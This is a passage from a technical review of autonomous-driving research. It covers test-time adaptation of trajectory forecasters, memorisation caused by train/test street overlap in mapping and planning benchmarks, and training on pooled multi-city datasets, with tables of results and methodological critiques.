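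*T4P* uses complete paths and updates every layer. In one of the setups that Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *T4P*, tested, the model sees two seconds of movement and predicts the next six. Ten seconds into a drive, an update works like this:

1. Take the map and the movements recorded between seconds 2 and 4.
2. Predict six paths for seconds 4 to 10 and compare the closest with the path the car really took. The squared distance is the regression loss.
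3. Hide some lanes, the past of some road users and the future of others, and let the network fill them in. The squared error is the reconstruction loss.
4. Add the losses and change every weight θ slightly in the direction that reduces the total: θ ← θ − η∇(L_reg + L_recon), with a learning rate η of 0.01.
5. Forecast seconds 10 to 16 with the new weights.

The model also keeps 128 numbers for each road user, which the updates change much faster, at a rate of 0.5. These numbers can record whether a driver is hesitant or brisk. When a recording ends, their averages for each class of road user become the starting values for that class in the next recording.

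The table compares final errors in metres for six predicted paths. MEK is an earlier method that updates the last layer with a Kalman filter and uses the same delayed paths.

| Move | Seconds ahead | Unadapted | MEK | Meta-learning | T4P | Change with T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION to nuScenes | 3 | 2.25 | 1.95 | 2.55 | 1.14 | −49% |
| INTERACTION to Lyft | 3 | 2.95 | 1.65 | 2.62 | 0.82 | −72% |
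| nuScenes to Waymo | 3 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.79 | 0.81 | −22% |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 6 | 2.58 | 2.37 | 2.57 | 1.82 | −29% |
| Waymo to Lyft | 6 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.18 | 1.17 | −13% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 6 | 2.22 | 2.14 | 2.98 | 1.78 | −20% |

T4P's two largest gains were for models trained on INTERACTION, which covers a narrow range of situations. Between the other datasets, T4P reduced the error by 13 to 29 per cent. Some of this reduction would probably also occur in the city where a model was trained, because learning individual drivers' habits helps in any city. From nuScenes to Lyft, nearly half of the improvement in average error came from the numbers T4P keeps for each road user. The comparison includes only moves between datasets, so it cannot separate the benefit of learning drivers' habits from the benefit of adapting to a new place.

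Meta-learning did worse than no adaptation in four of the six tests, which seems to contradict Ivanovic and colleagues. Park and colleagues attribute this to the special last layer that the updates require. Adding it to their own network raised the average final error over the three shorter tests from 2.07 to 4.50 metres before any adaptation, and the updates then reduced it to 2.32. So the updates worked in both studies, but the layer did not suit Park and colleagues' network.

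### Delay and drift

T4P learns from a path only once it is complete, which takes three or six seconds. When Park and colleagues had MEK learn from just the first half of each path, its average error over the three shorter tests rose from 0.69 metres to 0.91. Its final errors were the same as without updates, presumably because half a path doesn't show where the car ends up.

The delay matters most for road users who have just appeared, whose movements can be the most urgent to forecast. If a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van, the model has no completed path for that cyclist and must rely on what it has learned from other road users.

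Updates can also make a model worse. When a model trained on nuScenes was tested on Lyft, learning from observed paths alone gave a final error of 2.07 metres if only the output layers were updated, but 2.26 metres if all layers were. Training all layers on a few recent paths had begun to overwrite what the network learned from the source data. With the reconstruction loss added, updating all layers gave the best result, 1.82 metres. Another method, DUA, updates only the network's internal averages. It increased the mean final error in the six-second tests from 2.05 to 2.59 metres.

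These tests use recordings that average around 20 seconds, while a robotaxi drives all day. After an hour in a traffic jam, an updated model might predict that cars will hardly move even once the road clears. Since the car observes the true paths anyway, an engineer could run the original model alongside the updated one and switch back whenever the original has been more accurate.

Computing time also limits the updates. Real-time use requires ten forecasts per second in the three-second setup, and T4P met this requirement on one workstation graphics card while updating at every opportunity. Updating at every twentieth opportunity raised the speed to 24.2 forecasts per second, but the average error rose from 0.39 to 0.81 metres. MEK ran at 3.3 forecasts per second.

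### What each remedy needs from the new city

| Remedy | Local map | Other local data | When it can first help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenét+ | Lane centrelines | None | Immediately |
| Traffic rules | Road edges, crossings, stop lines | None | Immediately |
| Physics-guided model | Lanes | None | Immediately |
| Meta-learning | Optional | Movements observed in use | After one time step |
| T4P | Lane centrelines | Complete paths observed in use | After 3 or 6 seconds |

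The first three methods are zero-shot. They depend on the map instead of local recordings, and Frenét+ depends on it most. Ivanovic and colleagues note that nuScenes does not mark lanes through intersections. Frenét+ would therefore have no centreline to follow there, where forecasting is hardest.

Some local driving habits, such as Pittsburgh's customs for left turns, are not in any map or rule. They are a form of concept shift, which better coordinates or physics cannot correct, so only methods that keep updating during use can learn them. Frenét+ changes the input and T4P changes the weights, so combining the approaches looks feasible, but none of these studies tested that.

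## Test sets that revisit the training streets, 2023 onward

A model's score in its home city is a fair baseline only if the test drives cover streets that the training drives did not. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (December 2023) checked this for the two datasets that most online-mapping studies use. In nuScenes, 79.4 per cent of validation samples and 85.5 per cent of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45.0 and 41.9 per cent.

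The overlap arises because the datasets' makers assigned whole recordings to training, validation or testing, so that nearly identical frames would not end up in different sets. This is sensible for detecting road users, because a car waiting at a junction in one recording has usually gone by the next. But both datasets cover small areas (about 17 square kilometres for Argoverse 2, and less for nuScenes), so the recording vehicles kept returning to the same streets, where the kerbs and lane lines had not moved. Two recordings from different days can therefore have the same correct map.

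An online-mapping model is meant to draw the map from what its sensors detect, but if the test streets also appear in the training data, it can reproduce a memorised map instead. Suppose a training image shows a junction beside a brick warehouse, and the labels include a side road behind the building. If a test image shows the same warehouse from 3 metres further on, the model can reproduce the junction's map, including the side road, and shift it by 3 metres. It can score highly this way without detecting any kerbs, but locating itself on a memorised map doesn't help on streets it wasn't trained on.

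### New streets, then new cities

The study made two kinds of replacement split. For near extrapolation, it divided each city's map into hand-drawn regions, giving 70 per cent of the samples to training and 15 per cent each to validation and testing. It kept the mix of neighbourhoods similar across the three sets, along with the weather and time of day in nuScenes. It cut nuScenes recordings in two where they crossed a border between regions. Only about 1 per cent of nuScenes validation and test samples were then within 5 metres of a training sample, and none were in Argoverse 2. For far extrapolation, it held out whole cities or districts in turn and averaged the results.

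The table gives the mAP of MapTRv2, a model that draws the map from camera images. The distance limits for matching predicted lines to true ones are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

| Test | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| New streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| City-based folds, average | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, the model lost 46.5 points on new streets in familiar cities and another 4.8 on the city-based folds, so about nine-tenths of the total loss occurred within familiar cities. On Argoverse 2, the two losses were about equal, at 10.1 and 9.7 points.

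The nuScenes folds are a weak test of how models perform in a new city. Boston supplies 55 per cent of the samples, so the team kept it in the training set for both folds. One fold also trains on Singapore's One-North district and tests on two other Singapore districts, Queenstown and Holland Village. The other fold swaps the Singapore training and test districts. Either way, the model has already trained on Singapore's road markings and left-hand traffic. The Argoverse 2 folds hold out whole cities (Miami, Pittsburgh, or the other four together), so the 9.7-point drop there is a better guide to how much a change of city lowers scores once the overlap is removed. It is still a rough guide, since scores on the three folds ranged from 40.5 to 48.8.

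Each row of the table also uses different test streets, and the study has no target-trained reference to show how hard those streets are. The size of the fall depends a good deal on the test set. MapTRv2 scored 61.5 on the original nuScenes validation set and 26.7 on the new one, a fall of 35 points instead of 46. The new split also leaves fewer distinct streets to learn from. Adding the validation areas to the training data, which enlarged it by about a fifth, raised the test score from 26.2 to 28.7. A shortage of streets therefore explains some of the fall, but probably not most of it.

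The team ruled out two other explanations. The first was that maps near a border can overlap even when the vehicle positions do not, because mapping models predict about 30 metres ahead and behind. Removing every validation and test sample within 60 metres of a training sample changed MapTRv2's scores by less than half a point. The second was that MapTRv2's developers had tuned it too closely to the old split, but other learning rates and amounts of regularisation made little difference on the new one.

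### Roads that no camera could see

Some predictions are hard to explain unless the model memorized the location. In one nuScenes example, an earlier model called MapTR drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses images from a single moment, so it could not have seen them a few seconds earlier. When trained on the near-extrapolation split instead, it missed both. The team concedes that drawing a hidden line does not always prove memorization, because a model can sometimes infer the line from the road's width or from how annotators usually draw such places.

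*Localization Is All You Evaluate* used four times the usual number of training frames from the same nuScenes drives and kept the number of training steps about the same. Researchers normally train on two frames per second, but map labels are also available for the frames in between because the vehicle's position is known. With the extra frames, MapTRv2's score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split and by no more than 0.7 on new streets. The extra frames show the same streets from more positions, so one of them is more likely to closely match a test image, but they add almost nothing that a model could use on other streets.

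Argoverse 2 may have held up better simply because it contains more places. Its recordings cover 1.7 times as many 60-metre squares as those of nuScenes, and fewer of its original test samples had a training sample nearby. The team suggests instead that its denser sampling may work as a kind of augmentation, but their own result on nuScenes gives that idea little support.

### Which design choices still paid off

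The models ranked in largely the same order on the new splits as before, but some of their components helped less than results on the old benchmark had suggested.

One such part is lifting, the step that converts features from camera images into a view from above. MapTR uses a lifting technique called GKT, chosen because it scored best in MapTR's own tests. On new streets in nuScenes, GKT scored 19.0 and two alternatives scored 20.6 and 21.0, while on Argoverse 2 all three were within a point of each other. Another part is depth supervision, which trains the network to estimate distances as a side task. It had added 3.2 points to MapTRv2's score on the original nuScenes split. On new streets, it brought no significant gain in nuScenes and none at all in Argoverse 2. Combining it with two other side tasks still raised the Argoverse 2 score from 48.8 to 53.1.

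### Disjoint splits in use by 2026

Roddick and Cipolla had already divided nuScenes by place in 2020, and *StreamMapNet*, which presents another mapping model, also used a geographic split for its tests. In *MapLightning*, Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that 2.1 per cent overlap remained in the StreamMapNet split, against 0.9 per cent in the near extrapolation split. They made near extrapolation their main benchmark and retrained earlier models on it. The table compares nuScenes validation scores on all three splits.

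| Model | Original split | StreamMapNet split | Near extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 50.3 | 20.9 | 19.0 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 33.9 | 26.1 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 40.3 | 27.5 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 |

The improvement in the last row is small on the original split, where MapLightning leads MapTracker by 1.6 points. The lead is 5.5 points on the StreamMapNet split and 7.8 on near extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the small lead on the original split partly to memorisation, which raises every model's score.

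The same model's scores also differ by up to 13 points between the two disjoint splits. An extra 1.2 per cent of overlapping samples could not produce such a difference, so either the streets in one validation set are harder or the training runs differed. Most scores on the first two splits come from the models' original papers. A mapping score on "the geographic split" of nuScenes therefore means little unless readers know which split was used.

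Another approach is to keep the original split and group the results by how much each scene overlaps with the training data. Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *AerialFusionMapNet* for a model that combines camera images with an aerial photograph of the surroundings. For each validation scene, they calculated how much of the 60-by-30-metre area to be mapped around the vehicle was already covered by the training data. The model scored 87.2 in scenes with at least 80 per cent coverage, 62.8 in scenes with between 20 and 80 per cent, and 54.0 in scenes with at most 20 per cent. A version trained for a larger area, 100 by 50 metres, scored 90.1 in the high-coverage scenes and 39.3 in the low-coverage ones.

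For each area size, the scores come from a single trained model, so differences in training cannot explain the gaps between the groups. However, the low-coverage group for the smaller area contained only 283 of the 6,019 samples, about seven scenes' worth. The leak is also worse for this model than for most, because the aerial photograph of a given spot is the same file in training and validation, while camera images of a street change with traffic and weather.

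### Moving objects on repeated streets

Zheng and colleagues kept the original nuScenes split for their object-detection tests, reasoning that overlap matters less for objects that move. That is plausible, but overlap can also help a detector learn what to ignore. A detector that has seen a row of bollards in training is less likely to mistake them for pedestrians in the test. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* cites earlier work that also found geographic overlap in 3D object detection.

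*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It reports on SparseDrive, a camera-based network that performs every task from detection to planning, trained on the original nuScenes split and on a slightly modified version of the near extrapolation split.

| Task | Measure | Original split | New streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | mAP | 41.8 | 32.8 |
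| Tracking | AMOTA, a 0 to 100 score | 38.6 | 27.7 |
| Mapping | mAP | 55.1 | 22.3 |
| Forecasting of cars | minFDE, metres | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| Planning | Average distance from the human path, metres | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Planning | Collision rate, per cent | 0.08 | 0.79 |

Mapping lost about three-fifths of its score and detection about a fifth, as one would expect if most of the benefit of revisiting training streets comes from things that don't move. These figures don't prove that detectors memorise streets, because the two versions were tested on different scenes and the new scenes may be harder. SparseDrive is also trained on all its tasks together, so worse mapping could lower its other scores.

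If memory of the training streets does raise detection scores, cross-city studies overstate the gap between cities when their reference model, trained in the target city, is tested on streets where it was trained. Its score would include a gain from memory that a model new to the city could not have. Adaptation methods would then have closed a larger share of the real gap than the published figures suggest.

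Street overlap is less of a risk for forecasting tests on Argoverse 1, which has a disjoint split, than on nuPlan, which repeats routes. If a mapping model draws better maps because it trained on the test streets, the forecasts that use those maps may improve only slightly. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate copy of one forecasting design on each mapping model's maps and tested the copies on new streets in nuScenes. The minADE was 0.43 metres with MapTR's maps, which had an mAP of 12.2, and 0.41 metres with MapLightning's, which had an mAP of 32.4. A forecaster that learns from the map could still memorise how traffic usually moves through a particular junction, which this test does not measure.

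### Planners on the same scenes

The evidence for planning is better because Poh and colleagues also compared models on identical scenes, using NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. A planner receives sensor data from one moment and returns a path for the next four seconds, and a simulation scores that path from 0 to 100. As in nuPlan's closed-loop test, an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area can reduce the score to zero. In the original split, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

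The team made a disjoint split in which that share is 0.2 per cent and all four cities appear in every set. They trained each planner separately on the original training set and on the disjoint one, then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the original training set included other drives through the same places, which it did for many of the scenes. The last two columns give the lead, in points, of the version trained on the original set, separately for scenes where one of its training drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction and scenes where none had. The scores for DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser are averages over three training runs on each set.

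| Planner | Original training | Disjoint training | Lead where a training drive passed | Lead elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP has no sensors and plans from the car's own motion alone, so it cannot recognise a place. Its small loss indicates how much the change of training data matters by itself. The other three lost more than twice as much, and almost entirely at places they had visited. If the original training set had simply taught them to drive better, they would also have led on unvisited streets. (Latent TransFuser's negative figure comes from about ten drives of one vehicle in Singapore.)

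Training on a place helped DiffusionDrive about as much as training on the scene itself. The original version's lead was also about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on. Much of the loss came from complete failures, as the share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

Testing the versions on the same scenes was essential for measuring the loss. When the team tested each version on its own split's test set, as benchmarks normally do, the three planners with sensors lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. The disjoint test set was easier in some respects, which hid most of the loss. Comparisons between mapping splits have the same weakness, although a fall of 35 or 46 points is too large for the choice of streets alone to explain.

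DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw a map as a side task, and 65 per cent of the area they map is hidden, either outside the cameras' view or blocked from it. After original training, DiffusionDrive's IoU for road was 65 per cent on hidden ground and 66 per cent on visible ground. After disjoint training, it was 48 per cent on hidden ground and 54 per cent on visible ground. When DiffusionDrive was retrained without the map task, its drop in driving score remained 5.5 points, so a model can memorise places without being trained to map them.

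In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how well a planner could drive using memories of a place instead of cameras. They removed DrivoR's cameras and gave it stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the car's position, along with the car's current speed, acceleration and driving command. Without any view of current traffic, the planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. It did well partly because it drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense. The car's current motion, such as braking, also gives some information about the road ahead, and NAVSIM's four-second window leaves little time for other problems to arise. The same planner did much worse on two other benchmarks, both closed-loop.

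This experiment shows that a planner can score high on NAVSIM just by knowing a place, but not that ordinary planners do so, since they can read the road layout from their cameras. Löwens and colleagues doubt that ordinary planners memorise locations, because removing Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data did not lower its score there on the benchmark's second version. When Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the training data but tested on recorded scenes, two other planners scored about 11 points lower there. The second version partly uses computer-rendered views from positions the recording car never occupied, which may make a memorised place harder to recognise. Nobody has run the same-scene comparison on those views.

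## Training on many cities and datasets

Planners do best on streets that their training drives have covered, so a company could try to collect recordings varied enough that few new streets would be unfamiliar. It would then need no separate method for each city. Waymo's technical report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) gives this plan some support. With about 500,000 hours of driving data, performance improved as a power law of the computing budget, so each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same proportional gain. Englert and colleagues' segmentation tests also give it some support, because adapting to the target dataset stopped helping once the training data included two more labelled datasets.

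Training on more cities and datasets can cover more of the inputs a model will encounter in a new city, but learning theory suggests that it does not help when the same input has different correct answers in two places or under two sets of labelling rules.

### What has to match first

Datasets conflict most visibly in how they define classes. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, has one class for people, while Mapillary Vistas separates pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and other riders. A model trained on both therefore learns contradictory labels for a man on a scooter.

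Lidar datasets also differ in their boxes and coordinates. Waymo's boxes, for example, are wider than KITTI's by more than car sales figures can explain. The lidars sit at different heights above the road, so *Uni3D* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) adds 1.6 metres to heights in KITTI and 1.8 metres in nuScenes to put the ground at zero. The nuScenes lidar spreads its 32 beams over 40 degrees vertically, while Waymo's covers 20 degrees.

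Forecasting datasets differ in recording length and map detail. The last column shows the common format Feng and colleagues used in their UniTraj experiments.

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | nuScenes | UniTraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed movement | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Movement to predict | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Distance between map points | 0.2 to 2 m | about 0.5 m | about 1 m | 0.5 m |
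| Coordinates | 2D | 3D | 2D | 2D |
| Vehicle sizes | No | Yes | No | No |

A common format mostly keeps what every dataset can supply, so UniTraj drops Waymo's heights and vehicle sizes. The conversion also has to fill gaps in some datasets. Feng and colleagues treat all tracks as having ten positions per second, but Wilson and colleagues list only two per second for nuScenes, so the conversion presumably interpolates the rest.

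### Reconciling the labels of street images

*MSeg* (Lambert, Liu and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2020) combines seven segmentation datasets. Four show driving: Mapillary Vistas (worldwide), IDD (India), BDD (United States) and Cityscapes (Germany). The other three contain everyday and indoor scenes. All seven together have 316 differently named classes, which the team reduced to 194.

Merging two classes loses detail but requires no relabelling, whereas splitting a class requires people to relabel every object in it. The team split a class only if workers could sort its existing outlines without redrawing them, as they could with the people in COCO. Five workers sorted each batch, and the majority vote determined each label. They relabelled 221,323 objects, which took 1.34 years of combined working time.

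Each training batch contains the same number of images from each dataset, so COCO's 123,287 images do not outweigh the 3,475 from Cityscapes. To test the model on a dataset with broader classes, the team adds up the probabilities of the narrower classes each one covers. If a pixel has probabilities of 0.3 for motorcyclist, 0.2 for bicyclist and 0.1 for other rider, its probability for the Cityscapes class "rider" is 0.6.

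The table gives the mIoU on three driving datasets that are not in the pool.

| Training data | CamVid (UK) | WildDash (worldwide) | KITTI (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76.1 | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| BDD | 70.7 | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| IDD | 72.1 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 82.1 | 55.4 | 67.7 |
| All seven, naively merged | 56.3 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| All seven, common classes | 82.0 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
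| All seven, common classes and relabelling | 83.3 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Target-trained reference | 78.8 | None | 58.4 |

Naive merging did worse than Mapillary Vistas alone on CamVid and KITTI. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, because the naive model gets credit for a test class only if one of its own classes has exactly the same name. The common class list fixed most of the problem. Relabelling, which took more than a year of work, then changed the three scores by only 1.3, −0.7 and 1.5 points, although it helped more on indoor scenes.

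The pooled model beat both references, which probably had few local images to learn from. But a model trained on Mapillary Vistas alone came within about a point of the pooled model on CamVid and slightly beat it on KITTI. For ordinary streets, one dataset with worldwide coverage provided nearly all the benefit. The pooled model was clearly better on WildDash, which concentrates on bad weather and hazards but has only 70 test images.

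Merging classes also lowers a model's score on datasets that keep them separate. In a 2020 competition, the model scored 48.3 on the 46 Mapillary classes it could still tell apart but 34.2 on all 65, because it scored zero on the 19 that the team had merged into broader ones.

### Keeping lidar datasets from harming each other

Zhang and colleagues found that pooling lidar datasets can fail when their point ranges differ. Detectors for KITTI normally use only points up to 70.4 metres ahead of the car, while those for Waymo's data use points up to 75.2 metres away in all directions. When the team trained the detector Voxel-RCNN on both datasets without matching these ranges, its AP for Waymo vehicles was 26.9. With matched ranges, simply merging the two datasets gave an AP of 74.4, compared with 75.1 for training on Waymo alone.

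Even with the range matched, the plain merge scored only 32.1 for cars on KITTI, compared with 80.9 for training on KITTI alone. The pedestrian score fell by only 2 points, so conflicting car sizes are a plausible cause of the drop for cars. With another detector, PV-RCNN, the same merge lowered the Waymo score more than the KITTI score.

Uni3D makes three further changes. The simplest is to normalize each dataset's features separately, as Yang and colleagues did in ST3D++. For an internal feature x from dataset t, Uni3D uses that dataset's mean μ and variance v, while all datasets share the learned scale γ and offset β:

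output = γ(x − μ_t)/√(v_t + ξ) + β

Here ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in another. Values of 3 and 14 are each one standard deviation above their dataset's mean, so both become 1 before the learned scaling. If they were normalized with statistics from an equal mixture of the two datasets, they would become about −0.6 and 1.6, and later layers would have to learn to recognize the same object from two different values.

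Uni3D also has a module that picks out features useful in every dataset and adds them back to each dataset's own features. Uni3D gives each dataset a separate output layer, so the Waymo layer can return "vehicle" where the nuScenes layer returns "car". The table shows AP for Voxel-RCNN on Waymo and nuScenes, at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for vehicles or cars and 0.5 for the other classes.

| Training | Waymo: vehicle | Pedestrian | Cyclist | nuScenes: car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
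|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested dataset only | 75.1 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 39.1 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| Both, plain merge | 66.7 | 60.4 | 52.0 | 31.7 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| Both, ground aligned | 69.4 | 63.4 | 52.8 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| Both, Uni3D | 75.3 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 42.2 | 24.4 | 12.3 |

Simply merging the datasets lowered every score. Uni3D recovered the losses, but only nuScenes gained further from pooling. Waymo's scores did not change, although only a fifth of its training frames were used.

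This design has a drawback for a new city, because someone has to choose which dataset's statistics and output layer the detector uses. The choice is easy if a company drives everywhere with the same sensor and labelling rules, but then most of the conflicts that Uni3D resolves would not arise.

### Combined training for forecasts

Feng and colleagues trained three forecasters on each of three datasets separately and on all three combined. The table shows the brier-minFDE (lower is better) of MTR, the largest forecaster.

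| Trained on | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Models trained on Waymo's data transferred best, followed by those trained on Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes, and this order was the same for all three forecasters. Training on the combined data reduced MTR's error on nuScenes by 21 per cent, enough for first place on the public leaderboard at the time. It helped only slightly on Argoverse 2 and not at all on Waymo, which supplied nine-tenths of the combined data. AutoBot, which has 1.5 million parameters to MTR's 60.1 million, gained less on nuScenes and nothing on Argoverse 2, so a small network may lack the capacity to make use of a large dataset.

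Most of the improvement on nuScenes came from manoeuvres that are rare in that dataset. MTR's error fell from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight paths. Feng and colleagues also grouped cases by how far a simple extrapolation of the past track ended from the true position. Pooling the datasets reduced MTR's error from 4.52 to 2.97 where the extrapolation missed by 30 to 50 metres, but hardly changed it (4.25 and 4.20) where the extrapolation missed by 50 to 100 metres.

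The combined training set always includes data from the dataset used for testing, so these results do not show how a pooled model performs in an unseen place. A better test would be to train on two datasets and test on the third. According to Wilson and colleagues, Argoverse 2 also assigns its scenarios to training and testing at random, so its test set may include streets that appear in the training set.

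### More data or more varied data

Waymo's dataset is the largest and most varied of the three. To separate the effects of size and variety, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. The table compares these runs with runs on the full datasets, with each model tested on datasets it had not trained on.

| Trained on | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
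|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 30,000 | – | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 30,000 | 4.67 | – | 5.07 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 4.35 | – | 4.43 |
| Waymo | 30,000 | 4.42 | 4.04 | – |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.73 | 3.23 | – |

The order stayed the same with equal amounts of data, so size alone does not explain it, but size still mattered. On nuScenes, training on Waymo's data instead of the same amount from Argoverse 2 reduced the error by 0.25, and training on 60 times as much Waymo data reduced it by another 0.69. The extra trajectories also show more junctions and more ways of driving through them, so the second reduction is not due to volume alone.

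Variety in training data involves more than the number of places covered. Waymo's data transferred better than Argoverse 2's, although Wilson and colleagues count six cities in both datasets and more kilometres of road in Argoverse 2 (2,220) than in Waymo's (1,750). Waymo's data has about twice the share of turns and fewer easy cases, which suggests that the mix of manoeuvres matters as well as the map. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a similar finding for planners, that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

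The study that best separates the effect of more data from the effect of more locations used small robots that drive on pavements. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) used 4,565 hours of remote-controlled driving from 161 locations in 35 countries. They varied the number of locations and the amount of data from each, removed all data from within 95 kilometres of the test sites, and ran the trained models on robots in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. More data from the same locations soon stopped helping, but each doubling of the number of locations reduced failures by about 15 per cent. At that rate, halving the failures would take about 19 times as many locations.

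Local data still helped. Adding 25 hours from each test site to the training data reduced interventions from 0.86 to 0.67 per 100 metres of progress and raised the average distance before the first failure from 64 to 123 metres. Models trained only on local data did worst, at 1.86 interventions, partly because one of the four could only drive straight ahead. The robots steer by camera without a map and don't have to follow lanes or signals, so the 15 per cent figure may not hold for cars.

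For cars, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of volume on unseen streets. They trained camera-based planners on between 16 and 8,192 hours from more than ten countries and tested them in separate regions. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the final error over three seconds from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or less than 3 per cent. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, their fitted curve is

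error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The curve gives an error of 0.581 at 8,192 hours, and unlimited data of the same kind could reduce that by only 7 per cent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 5 per cent reduction would take 273,000 more hours. The limit depends partly on the network, since a larger one matched the smaller one's best score with about 3,000 hours. They did not vary the number of places separately, so the curve does not measure what 1,000 hours from a new country would add.

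Maps can add variety to training without recorded driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained simulated drivers by having them practise against each other. It kept the human driving data fixed and varied the number of scenarios from 10 to 50,000. Each scenario had a road layout and starting positions and speeds. The drivers performed far better on unseen maps when trained on more scenarios.

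### A diversity test that included the test cities

*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization in Zero-Label JEPA Driving* (Jaiswal, July 2026) makes the most direct claim about cities, concluding that geographic diversity predicts transfer better than data volume does. Jaiswal trained world models (networks that predict how a scene will develop) on nuPlan and tested them on Argoverse 2 scenarios that the paper describes as coming from Miami and Austin.

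The model needs no human labels for its training objective. It receives the positions, speeds and headings of the car and its 20 nearest neighbours over 50 time steps. An encoder turns the first 30 steps into a list of 512 numbers, from which a predictor estimates the list for the last 20 steps. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first's, computes the actual list. The "surprise score" is the mean squared difference between the two lists:

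s = ‖z_pred − z_target‖²/512

All four training conditions used the same network and settings, and the test set had 24,988 scenarios.

| Training data | Scenarios | Runs | Mean surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 3 | 0.273 ± 0.008 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 3 | 0.228 ± 0.015 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 1 | 0.264 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 3 | 0.236 ± 0.009 |

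With the same amount of data, the mixed training set lowered the score by 16.5 per cent. However, the mixed set includes Argoverse 2 training data, so the test cities were not new to that model. It was sampled at random from about 63,000 nuPlan and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios, so roughly three-quarters of it came from the dataset used for testing. The comparison therefore shows that training on data from the target dataset helps, but it does not show that diversity does.

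nuPlan covers four cities and Argoverse 2 covers six, so the "one geography" label fits neither dataset. *Efficient Motion Prediction* (2024) gives 24,988 as the size of Argoverse 2's full validation set, so the test scenarios probably came from all six cities, including Pittsburgh, which is also in nuPlan.

The comparison with 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios is the main evidence against data volume as the explanation, but it comes from a single training run. Training became unstable after about 30 epochs, so Jaiswal used the best version of the model from before then and advises caution about the result.

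The scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model's error is measured in the values its own encoder produces. If one encoder's values were all 10 per cent smaller, its score would fall by 19 per cent even though its predictions were no better, and the paper describes no step that fixes the scale. Jaiswal proposed the score as a measure of how complex a scene is, so a lower average could also mean that a model fails to capture that complexity. Training the models without Miami and Austin and comparing their forecast errors there in metres would avoid both problems.

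### Places outside the pool

Lambert and colleagues' results show that a model can score much lower in a country missing from its training pool. On the Indian dataset, IDD, a model trained on Mapillary Vistas scored 50.6 and one trained on IDD scored 64.9. On Cityscapes and BDD, the Mapillary model was 5.6 and 4.1 points behind the models trained on those datasets. Mapillary's worldwide coverage therefore left a much larger gap in India than in Germany or the United States. Some of the gap may come from missing classes, since only IDD labels auto-rickshaws and a model cannot learn that label from the other datasets. A model trained on the full pool, which includes IDD, scored 65.3 on IDD.

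Pooling datasets also did little to improve lidar detection in Germany. Zhang and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on Waymo, nuScenes or both, then tested it on the German dataset KITTI, where a detector trained on KITTI itself scores 83.2 for cars.

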